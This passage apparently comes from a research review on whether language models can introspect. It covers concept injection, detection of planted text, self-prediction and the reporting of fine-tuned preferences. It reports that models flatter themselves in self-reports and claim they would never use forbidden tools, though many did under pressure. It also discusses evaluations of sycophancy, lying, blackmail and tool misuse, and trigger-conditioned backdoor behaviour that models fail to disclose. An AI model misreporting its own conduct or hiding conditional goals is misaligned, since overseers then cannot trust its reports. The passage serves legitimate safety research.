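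This addresses some of the criticisms. An injection confined to the earlier conversation can't push the model toward a word while it is answering, and a general increase in uncertainty probably wouldn't depend so much on a factual explanation in the prompt. Lederman and Mahowald are not fully convinced. They accept that traces of the injected concept remain in the model, but a trace can make a word more likely without the model recognizing anything.

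In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, report that detection works across diverse prompts with no false alarms and is strongest in the model's trained role as an assistant. This resolves the worry that Lindsey's earlier result depended on one lucky wording. It doesn't by itself resolve Singh and colleagues' objection, since a detector of general oddness could be just as robust.

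The broadest check so far is *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), a review with new experiments, published on December 4. Shiller repeated the existing tests on a wide range of models and measured how much of the results rival explanations could account for. He also looked at how models' denials could hide introspection. Models often deny having mental states because of how they see themselves as AIs, so a "no" may not mean that they detected nothing. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most promising models belong to companies that don't let outsiders alter the models' activations. Since similar behavior in open models has simpler explanations, Shiller argues that researchers inside those companies now have to show that their models are different.

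There is good evidence that an injection can cause a model to report that something is unusual, by a path that doesn't run through the text, but much less evidence that the model can identify what the unusual thing is.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

In his second test, Lindsey shows the model an ordinary sentence, such as one about a painting that hangs crookedly on a wall, and asks what word comes to mind. He writes the model's answer himself, as a prefill, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Then he asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

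Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's response to a sentence about a crooked painting, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model typically says it was an accident. This is weak evidence of introspection, because any reader could see that bread has nothing to do with crooked paintings. So Lindsey repeated the test and injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. With the right layer and strength, the model was much more likely to say it had meant the word.

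| What happens inside the model | What is on the page | Typical effect on the model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | "Bread", then the question | It calls the word an accident |
| Bread injected before the word | The same | It claims the word as intended more often |
| Another concept injected before the word | The same | A smaller effect, if any |
| Bread injected after the word, during the question | The same | No similar effect |

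If models judged their intentions purely by self-inference, all four rows would have the same verdict, because the sentence, the word and the question are identical. An outside reader would have no reason to say "accident" in one case and "intended" in another, so the difference must come from the activations.

The last row rules out the simpler explanation that injecting bread at any point makes the model more likely to accept the word. If that were true, an injection during the question should work at least as well, since that is when the model works out its answer. It doesn't work, because the verdict depends on the activations that were present before the word. When a model produces a token, it can use the activations of earlier tokens as well as the tokens themselves, so it can compare the word with what it was preparing to say at the time. A bread pattern injected afterwards is in the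 wrong place for this comparison.

It is still unclear whether the model is consulting an intention. Lindsey points out that it could instead be working out again what it would have said, using anything from the plain text to a finished plan. The injection may have changed what the model associated with the sentence about the painting, so that bread seemed a natural response. Lindsey confirmed that the model could still repeat the sentence correctly, so the injection had not overwritten the words, but it could have changed their associations. In that case the model would be inferring its intention from internal evidence that no reader could see.

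The models clearly invented the reasons they gave. Once Opus 4.1 had claimed the word, it made up a story about why the word had come to mind, much as people explain a choice they didn't make when someone has swapped it for their own. In one example the story was so strange that the model withdrew its claim, while in another the story was plausible and the model stood by it. So a model may have some access to whether it was about to say a word and still not know why.

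### Reading one's own writing

Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models answer the same 20 questions and then measured each model's entropy as it read every answer. All five were less uncertain when reading their own answers than when reading the other models'. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. The gap remained when the researchers had all the models write like pirates. A version of Llama with only pretraining showed no gap.

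Part of the explanation seems to be surprise, which is −ln *p* for a token to which the model gave probability *p*. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. A model reading its own text finds few tokens with high surprise, because the text is similar to what it would have produced next. G. and Lindsey found a pattern in Llama's activations that tracks surprise, and they could raise or lower the model's entropy by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

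They call this recognition, but it needn't involve any thought like "I wrote this". Someone else's text would have the same effect if it matched the model's expectations. The information is partly private, because another reader can't tell how surprising a word was to Llama without knowing Llama's probabilities or having a model similar enough to estimate them.

G. and Lindsey then tested what happens when a model has to identify whether the text in its response is its own. They wrote eight pairs of requests. One request in each pair leaves the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other specifies a topic, such as haggis. Over 50 attempts at each open request, the finished Llama model was much more likely to keep choosing the same topic than the version that had only been pretrained. When they planted "Haggis is" at the start of an answer to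 the open request, the model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the request specified haggis. The model seems to have settled on a different food before its first word.

In the main experiment, Llama answered a request and then reported whether someone else had written the start of its answer. G. and Lindsey changed the stored topic by replacing the model's memory of the request. In the five topics where the model reliably detected a short planted opening, it had originally given the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. When they replaced the memory of the open request with that of a request for haggis, or the equivalent in other topics, this probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. They could also make the model wrongly conclude that its answer was planted, by giving it the memory of a request for haggis after it had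 freely written about another food. This worked in all eight topics for at least some timings of the swap.

The swap is less precise than the injection of bread, because the memory of a request for haggis contains the request as well as any plan that came from it. Llama may have only checked whether its answer fitted the request it now remembered. A person with the same false memory would make the same mistake. So the verdicts before any swap are better evidence of a plan. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", so a reader who saw only the page would have little reason to suspect it, yet Llama did. Llama might have noticed the abrupt style of the opening, but the topic seems to have mattered too, because the swap reversed the verdict without changing the style.

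A model can react internally to a surprising text as foreign and, when asked, judge the text's origin by a different process. The swap worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was finished, just before the verdict, so the model appears to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict. They also split the swap's effect into a part along the patterns for surprise and entropy and a part outside them. The first part alone didn't change the verdict, while the second reproduced the whole effect. Something similar may happen in people whose pupils widen at a swapped photograph even though they report nothing wrong.

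### Spotting planted preferences

These experiments used single words and topics. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted preferences. They started with 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games, and for each model kept only the questions it answered the same way across seven phrasings. They then planted text arguing for one of the options, as the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been planted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without writing out any reasoning first.

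When the planted text went against its real preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9–35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never disowned text that was really its own. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on planted and genuine text, puts this in perspective:

(35% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 68%

At the lower end, Opus scored 55%, compared with 50% for a model that always answered "me". The question was deliberately hard. With the most helpful instructions Wang and colleagues tried, Opus detected 95% of the planted reasoning. Warning models in advance also helped, but they then wrongly denied writing more of their own text.

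Wang and colleagues separately recorded whether the model returned to its usual preference. After planted reasoning, Opus did so 48.6% of the time. In a quarter of those trials, it returned to its usual preference while claiming the planted reasoning as its own, so a preference can survive a false record that the model doesn't detect. When the planted text was the start of an answer, Opus disowned it but still followed the planted preference in 28% of trials. Across all the models and types of planted text, the correlation between detecting the text and resisting it was only 0.08.

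Much of the detection relied on clues that any attentive reader could use. Claude models flagged planted reasoning much more often if a different model had rephrased it, and less often if it imitated their own style. In long records of programming work, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim authorship when the work had succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some transcripts contained leftover formatting tags, and removing them changed the verdicts considerably. A reader who knew how Claude usually writes could draw the same conclusions from these clues, so this part of the ability is self-inference.

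Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, found that ten open models claimed to have intended about a quarter of the harmful replies planted on them. When the models disowned a planted reply, they mostly cited their safety rules. This is inference from character. The model concludes that it can't have meant the reply because a model like it wouldn't say such a thing.

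### From a planted word to a goal

A model could be very good at detecting injected concepts and still be unable to detect its own goals. These experiments provide the strongest evidence for an ability to notice when something is abnormal, but a model's own goals are part of its normal state. If training has given a shopping assistant a preference for cheap appliances, that preference is active in every conversation about appliances. A mechanism that compares the assistant's current state with its normal one would therefore not detect the preference.

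Models can name an injected concept correctly at least some of the time, but if Lederman and Mahowald are right, this happens because the injection makes the correct word more likely. A preference for low prices could affect an answer in the same way, by making the word "price" more likely when a customer asks what the assistant cares about. The preference would then have caused a true report. But the report would be unreliable, because anything else that made "price" more likely, such as a customer who keeps talking about money, would have the same effect.

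The test with "bread" comes closer to the question of goals, because an intention to say something is at least a state that guides behavior. It shows that a model's claims about what it meant can depend on earlier activations as well as on the transcript. But the intention covers a single word and lasts for a moment. Someone can know they were about to say "haggis" without knowing what they generally try to achieve, or why haggis came up. The models' invented explanations for "bread" suggest that access to what it was about to say doesn't give a model this other knowledge.

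A model with one kind of introspective access may not have another. In Opus 4.1, injections affected the intention test most at a layer just over halfway through the model, while injections at the layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect on the test. Lindsey takes this as a sign that models use several narrow mechanisms rather than a general faculty of introspection. He leaves open whether models can detect injected preferences or behavioral tendencies, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that knowledge of preferences may work differently.

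Models do, however, have internal states that such a mechanism could detect. In another of Lindsey's experiments, he had Claude models copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The pattern for aquariums was stronger in their activations than when he had told them not to think about it. In Opus 4 and 4.1 it faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had practically no influence on what they wrote. A model can evidently hold something in its activations that neither a reader of its output nor the model itself, using self-inference, would discover.

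## Can a model predict its own behavior better than an outsider can?

If a model has information about itself that nobody else can get, it should predict its own behavior better than anyone else can. Researchers can test this without looking inside the model. They ask it how it would behave in a situation, then put it in that situation and check its prediction.

An outsider might predict a model's behavior as well as the model itself can, so researchers also measure cross-prediction, in which model B is trained on examples of model A's behavior and then predicts how A will behave. If A predicts its own behavior better than B does, A presumably has information that B could not get from the examples.

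### Predicting the second character

Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and models from Meta's Llama 3 family in the study that made this the standard test, first posted in 2024. They showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict one feature of its reply, such as the second character, without writing the reply first. They found the correct answer by giving the model the prompt on its own and checking its reply. They fine-tuned each model to answer these questions about itself, and fine-tuned other models to answer the same questions about it.

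| Model to predict | Accuracy when it predicted itself | Accuracy when the other model predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained just by one of them being better at this kind of question. GPT-4o was generally more capable, yet it predicted Llama's behavior much less accurately than Llama did.

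Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o again to change how it replied to prompts, without training it further in self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had memorized facts about itself during the earlier training, its predictions should have kept matching its old behavior.

The ability had limits. For some features, mostly those of long replies, the models did no better than someone who always guesses the most common behavior. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers. The training did not clearly improve their scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

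### Silent rehearsal and imperfect copies

Self-simulation, in which a model works out the reply it would give and then reports on it, would explain both the successes and the failures. A person asked for the second letter of their answer to "What is the capital of France?" thinks "Paris" and says "a". A model could do something similar in the computation that produces its answer, as long as the reply is short. It could not work out several paragraphs that way, which Binder and colleagues suggest is why their models failed on long replies.

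A person who answers "a" has an advantage in predicting that answer over an observer who doesn't know what they would say, but has learned very little about themselves. A model likewise learns very little about its general preferences by predicting a single choice.

A model may sometimes be able to predict its own behavior without simulating it. In an experiment in *Me, Myself, and π*, the researchers fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. Afterwards, the model could often say what its first or second word would be, although it had never been trained on questions of that kind. The researchers see this as a way for introspection to arise without explicit training. But the fine-tuning had tied each prompt to a word, so the model may just have produced that word whenever it saw the prompt.

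Another problem is that B is an imperfect copy of A. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of Llama's behavior doesn't turn it into Llama. Llama could be better at predicting its own behavior just because GPT-4o still differs from it, and a closer copy might have done as well as Llama.

Even with Binder and colleagues' design, a model doesn't always predict its own behavior better than another model can. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about their own behavior and on claims about each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. Both models are small, so larger ones might still have an advantage.

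### A model and its near twins

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* addresses the problem of imperfect copies by including nearly identical models. The researchers tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Some pairs differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

They compared two ways of finding out which of two sentences a model considers more grammatical. One is to ask it. The other is to calculate how likely the model is to produce each sentence:

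direct preference = ln *P*(sentence 1) − ln *P*(sentence 2)

Suppose a model assigns a natural log probability of −20 to "The cats sleep" and −23 to "The cats sleeps". The difference is 3, so the model is about 20 times as likely to write the correct sentence. If it can introspect on these probabilities, its stated judgments about which sentence is correct should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

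A model's stated judgments correlated no more strongly with its own probabilities than with those of nearly identical models, and the correlation with its own never exceeded 0.25. Judgments did tend to match another model's probabilities better when the two models were more similar. But once the researchers accounted for this similarity, a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict, and if anything slightly worse.

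They got the same result when models chose the better next word for 4,000 pieces of text. Some of these were nonsense sentences or random strings of words, which have no correct answer that would lead different models to make the same choice.

This is good evidence that similarity can look like self-knowledge, but it doesn't show that similarity explains Binder and colleagues' result. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, and this study did not. It also asked different questions. "Is this sentence grammatical?" is a question about English, so a model can do what the user asked by applying the rules of grammar, without consulting its own probabilities. This study's researchers accept that other settings or larger commercial models might give a different result.

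Lindsey takes both studies to mean that models are better at modeling themselves than at modeling others because each has access to its own learned concepts. He thinks this advantage doesn't require any explicit awareness of how they process information.

### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* also introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks that the researchers gave to ten models in early 2026, including GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash. The models had no special training for the tasks and had to make predictions without writing out any reasoning.

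| Task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own reply | 38–60% |
| Predict which side it will take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length | 54–70% |
| Work out which of five similar questions led to one of its replies | 36–61% |
| Write ten clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

Models were generally better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (*p* = 0.021). This suggests that models have some advantage even without fine-tuning. But the other models had no training on the behavior they were predicting, which could explain the gap by itself. This makes it a weaker test of privileged access than Binder and colleagues' version.

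The ethical dilemmas produced a more interesting result. The researchers recorded how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose each side after reasoning at length. They compared this with what it predicted it would choose and with what it chose when it had to answer immediately. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

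Suppose the model chooses to tell a painful truth 90% of the time after reasoning, predicts that it will do so 80% of the time, and does so 50% of the time when it answers immediately. The divergence from its choices after reasoning is about 0.04 for the prediction and 0.37 for the immediate answers. GPT-5.2's predictions were also closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers were, so it could apparently predict how reasoning would change its answers.

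Another explanation is that asking for a prediction makes the model consider the dilemma more carefully. The researchers found some evidence for this in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. When they asked it to predict its choice, one of its layers drew on more of the text than when they asked it simply to choose, and this accounted for about 24% of the change in its answer at that layer. They suggest that drawing on more of the text leads the model to analyze the dilemma more broadly, as it would in writing. If so, the model is partly doing that reasoning early rather than looking up what it tends to decide.

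### Twelve models describe themselves

Binder and colleagues asked models about single replies, while Blandfort and Pawar asked them how they tend to behave, which is much closer to asking about a goal. Blandfort and Pawar used nine evaluations, covering demographic bias, exam performance, giving in to users, choosing wrong answers for extra points, misuse of tools, lying under pressure, two measures of how an airline service agent handles forbidden requests, and harmful actions such as blackmail. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without reasoning and counted these as separate models, for a total of twelve.

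In one test, Blandfort and Pawar measure sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. Llama 3.3 70B answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. Whenever it gets one right, the user insists that a different option is correct. Blandfort and Pawar record how often Llama gives in for each subject, then ask Llama how often it would give in.

Llama answered 0% for every subject, so its answers contained no information about where it was more or less likely to give in. It also answered 0% when the question was about a capable AI assistant in general. When Blandfort and Pawar showed it the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behavior at 0.20. The average behavior of the other models, which they calculated without asking Llama anything, correlated more strongly with Llama's behavior, at 0.37.

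They tried fifteen prediction methods in all. The following table gives the main results, averaged over models and evaluations.

| Information available | Who answers | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
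| The model's record in other situations | An outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | Nobody; this is just an average | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. With the exact items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could be due to chance. Other models' descriptions of *themselves* predicted a model's behavior better than its own description did.

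The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 is less clear, because Claude might be better at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of six models read its own record and the others'. The correlation was 0.24 when models read their own record and 0.25 when they read another model's, so a record of past behavior helped the model that produced it no more than it helped the others.

Models' answers based on the exact items correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and at 0.25 with the behavior of other models. The difference of 0.02 is too small to be much evidence that models have special knowledge of their own behavior.

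These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing personal for them to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the personal share of a model's behavior as

1 − (*r*/*c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between its behavior and the average of the other models, and *c* is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, for example, the personal share is about 0.56. In the evaluations, it ranged from 0.04 for exam performance, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for the airline agent. So on some tests there was a great deal for a model to know about itself, although part of this may be behavior that no model could ever describe.

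One of Blandfort and Pawar's results may reflect some self-knowledge. After they took the other models' behavior into account, a model's item-by-item predictions about itself still added a little information, with a remaining correlation of 0.12. This could also come from reading the items in a way that the other models' average doesn't capture. Frontier models' self-reports were better than those of the smaller models by 0.02, but the uncertainty runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so the study can't rule out a modest improvement.

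### "I would not"

The word "you" did change the models' answers, mostly by making them more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, models gave estimates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Their estimates for themselves were also below their actual rates, by an average of 19 percentage points across all nine evaluations. On exam performance, where a high rate reflects well on the model, "you" raised the estimate by 7 percentage points.

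The models seem to interpret the two questions differently. When asked how often *you* would do something, they tend to state a policy, such as "I would not", and answer exactly 0, but they estimate a frequency when asked about a typical assistant. In the tool misuse evaluation, every model answered that it would never use the forbidden tool, though many used it under pressure.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text and describe it in the first person. Nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. For example, Variengien (2026) found in *LLMs don't know who they are* that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without a system prompt, could identify their family but not their tier or version. They also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar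 scores on an index of capability. The models barely changed their estimates even when they could use the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the changes came from working out when their training data ended and assuming they must be a model released after that.

### A moving target

Special training might teach models about their own tendencies even if ordinary training doesn't. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to look at a group of sample questions and predict how many out of 100 such questions they would answer with "yes". They took the correct figures from each model's own measured behavior.

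All four models became much better at predicting their behavior, but the training also changed that behavior. The same weights produce both a model's description of itself and its behavior, so adjusting them to improve the description can also change the behavior.

For example, suppose a model answers "yes" to 60 questions out of 100, and that training it to report a figure *x* causes it to answer "yes" to 50 + *x*/3 of them. (The formula is invented for illustration.) Training it to report 60 makes it answer "yes" to 70, so its report is correct only for the model before training. If the researchers start again from the original model each time, training it to report 70 produces about 73 "yes" answers, and training it to report 73 produces about 74. The report and the behavior agree at 75, because 50 + 75/3 = 75. In real training, they may not converge so neatly.

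The size of the problem varied between models. Blandfort and Pawar measured how much more often each model endorsed a behavior when endorsing it meant saying "yes" rather than "no". Training shifted this gap by 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B, so a single round came close to a stable result for Gemma. They conclude that researchers should measure a model's behavior again after training and compare its reports with the new measurements.

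A model's behavior can also become easier for everyone to predict. After training, Gemma's self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.41, but predictions of its bias based on other models' behavior also improved by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them. Only the remaining 0.29 is a sign of better self-knowledge. Most of the gains did not carry over to other evaluations.

### One reply or a general tendency

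The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. Much of the disagreement disappears when we separate predicting a single reply from describing a tendency across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tested this directly by training four models on 30,000 questions like those of Binder and colleagues, then asking the models about both single replies and general tendencies.

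| Model | Accuracy on single replies, before and after | Correlation of self-reports with general behavior, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

The models became much better at predicting single replies, but their descriptions of how they generally behave hardly improved. This confirms that models can learn to predict their own replies, but not that they do so better than an outsider, because these figures don't include one model's predictions of another's replies.

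Blandfort and Pawar suggest a reason for the difference. When a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the reply it will give, and training can teach it to report that information. A tendency spans many situations and no single run of the model computes it, so training can only teach the model to recall a stored description of itself, such as "I answer yes to about 83 of 100 questions like these". They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not look at the models' activations.

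This explanation is plausible but incomplete. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact test items, they asked for a prediction for each one and averaged the results. A model could have simulated its response to each item, yet training on single replies did not reliably improve these predictions either. But the behavior was often harder to simulate than the second character of a reply. In the sycophancy test, for example, the model has to predict how it will react to a user who disagrees with it. Binder and colleagues' models also had no advantage on that kind of question. Privileged access, where it exists, therefore seems to cover simple features of the next reply better than anything that depends on how a conversation develops.

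*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence of a broader advantage. The researchers tested whether outside models could predict a model's behavior better when given that model's explanations of its own answers. These explanations helped more than explanations of the same behavior by models from other families, even when those models were more capable. Some models could have based their explanations on their written reasoning, but Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any, showed the advantage too. The objection about imperfect copies still applies, because a nearly identical model might have explained the behavior equally well.

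A goal is a tendency, so Blandfort and Pawar's results are more direct evidence of whether a model knows its goals than results on single replies are. But their evaluations do not cover reports of preferences that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

Some information about a tendency may still be available in a single run of the model. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering a factual question, whether they would get it right. On questions similar to the training examples, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. On other subjects, it followed how consistently they gave the same answer, so a model that would name the same wrong capital every time would be confident. The models had learned something general about how consistent their answers were, but not about whether those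 answers were right.

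## Can a model report a preference when it cannot see its own choices?

The tendencies that Blandfort and Pawar asked about were by-products of ordinary training. Researchers can also give a model a preference deliberately, so they know in advance what a true self-report would be. They fine-tune the model on choices that all follow one unstated rule. Then, in a new conversation with none of those choices in the context window, they ask the model what it prefers.

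The clearest behavioral test of whether models must observe their own choices to know their preferences is to fine-tune a preference into a model, then ask about it when the model can't reread its choices. No training document describes the preference, and if researchers pick it at random, general knowledge of assistants doesn't help either. A correct answer must then come from something that fine-tuning changed inside the model. But the model could still be simulating a choice or recalling a stored self-description.

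### Risky bets and insecure code

Betley, Bao and colleagues introduced this method in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they fine-tuned models to choose gambles over safer options, then asked, "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" In the example Lindsey gives, the model answers "Risk-seeking". In a second experiment, they trained models to write code with security flaws and asked them how secure their code was. In a third, models played the game Make Me Say, in which they had to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it themselves. Afterwards the models had to say which word they wanted to hear, and of the three tasks this comes closest to reporting a goal.

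In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments on open Gemma and Qwen models. They trained adapters, small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

| Trained behavior | Adapter on every layer | Smallest possible adapter, on one layer | One added direction |
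|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The perfect score for risk is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model trained to pick the risky option could answer this by picking the risky option again. Other questions were less like the training task, such as a request to rate the model's appetite for risk from 0 to 100.

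The last two columns show how little has to change inside the model. The smallest adapter can only add multiples of one fixed pattern to the activations of a single layer. Researchers call such a pattern a direction, and adding one is the same operation as concept injection. Bozoukov and colleagues also replaced the adapter with a direction they added themselves, and the model described itself about as well.

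Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already found this for risk in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, using Google's Gemma 3 12B. Their adapter pushed the activations along nearly the same line whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The direction for safe choices made certain words more likely, including "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several other languages. They suggest that the model already had a general representation of caution or risk, which many of its processes use. In their account, fine-tuning strengthens that representation, which affects both the model's choices and its description of itself.

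Lindsey takes this as a sign that models' knowledge of their tendencies is at least partly introspective. The same direction causes both the gambling and the answer "risk-seeking", so the report depends on the state it describes. But, as with injected concepts, the direction may just make the word "risk" more likely in many kinds of answers. We could check by asking the same model about a cautious accountant. If it called the accountant risk-seeking too, its answer about itself would be weak evidence of introspection.

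The directions also seem specific to their subject. Those for risk and for insecure code were almost unrelated, and swapping them produced correct self-descriptions only 10–22% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't seem to activate a general ability in the model to describe itself.

Conditional preferences are harder for models to report. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. It learned to do this almost perfectly, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that its behavior depended on a trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites this as a limit on what models can report without further training. This limit matters for safety because developers would especially want a model to disclose a harmful goal that affects its behavior only in rare circumstances.

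### Choosing a washing machine for Gregor Samsa

"Risk-seeking" is a single word, and a model might hit on it by having risk on its mind in some vague way. Plunkett and colleagues made the reports much harder to get right by asking for five numbers. Each of their 100 characters scores options by the weighted sum described earlier, with five randomly drawn weights *w*ᵢ. With the step that puts the attributes on a common scale written out, the utility of an option is:

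*U*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the raw value of attribute *i* (in decibels or dollars, for example), and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range, so the fraction lies between 0 and 1.

In a later version of the experiment, one of the characters is Gregor Samsa, from Kafka's *The Metamorphosis*, who chooses between washing machines. Suppose his weights and two of his options are as follows (the numbers are made up):

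| Attribute (range) | Weight | Machine A | Machine B | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (40–80 dB) | −100 | 50 | 70 | −25 | −75 |
| Price ($300–1,300) | −40 | 800 | 500 | −20 | −8 |
| Capacity (5–10 kg) | +60 | 7 | 9 | +24 | +48 |
| Cycle time (30–130 min) | +20 | 80 | 60 | +10 | +6 |
| Water use (30–80 liters) | +10 | 50 | 40 | +4 | +2 |
| Utility | | | | −7 | −27 |

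Samsa picks A, although B is cheaper, larger and faster and uses less water. The model receives the two descriptions and the answer "A", but no indication that noise determined the choice. It has to infer that from many such choices. Common sense would mislead it here, since few people want a slower machine that uses more water.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate how heavily the models weighed each attribute. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models had to imagine making a choice for a character and rate how heavily they weighed each attribute from −100 to 100, without saying what they would choose.

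The reported weights correlated with the weights behind the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. When the researchers asked the original models the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The original models had not been trained on the characters' choices, so the fine-tuned models' reports contained information about what they had learned, though a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

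The researchers then trained the models to report their weights more accurately, using the correct weights for half of the characters and testing on the other half, then swapping the halves. The correlations between reported and actual weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below those of people choosing between homes. The training also helped with 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean, whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. The models chose for these characters according to their own idea of what each would want. Here the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

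The improvement may come from better self-knowledge, or from learning how to use the scale. A person asked to rate how heavily they weigh noise might say +100 because it matters enormously to them, when the expected answer is −100 because they want less of it. A few dozen examples would clear up that misunderstanding for both old and new characters. Common sense can also help with the new characters, since the models' choices for them are based on common sense.

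### The report arrives later than the preference

OpenAI's models are closed, so Plunkett and colleagues could not look inside them. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with adapters on the open Qwen3 models. They measured decision performance, which is the correlation between the weights behind the model's choices and the intended weights, and faithfulness, which is the correlation between the weights behind its choices and the weights it reports.

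Models of every size learned to choose well, but of the five they tested, only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report its new preferences. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, faithfulness ended up below zero, which the researchers cannot fully explain. In the largest model, the ability to report appeared long after the ability to choose:

| Saved copy of the model | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
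|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000, the model already made much the same choices as Samsa would but could barely describe what Samsa cared about. By checkpoint 3000 it could describe this, although it had been trained only on choices. This let the researchers compare two versions of one model that behaved alike and differed mainly in how accurately they described their behavior.

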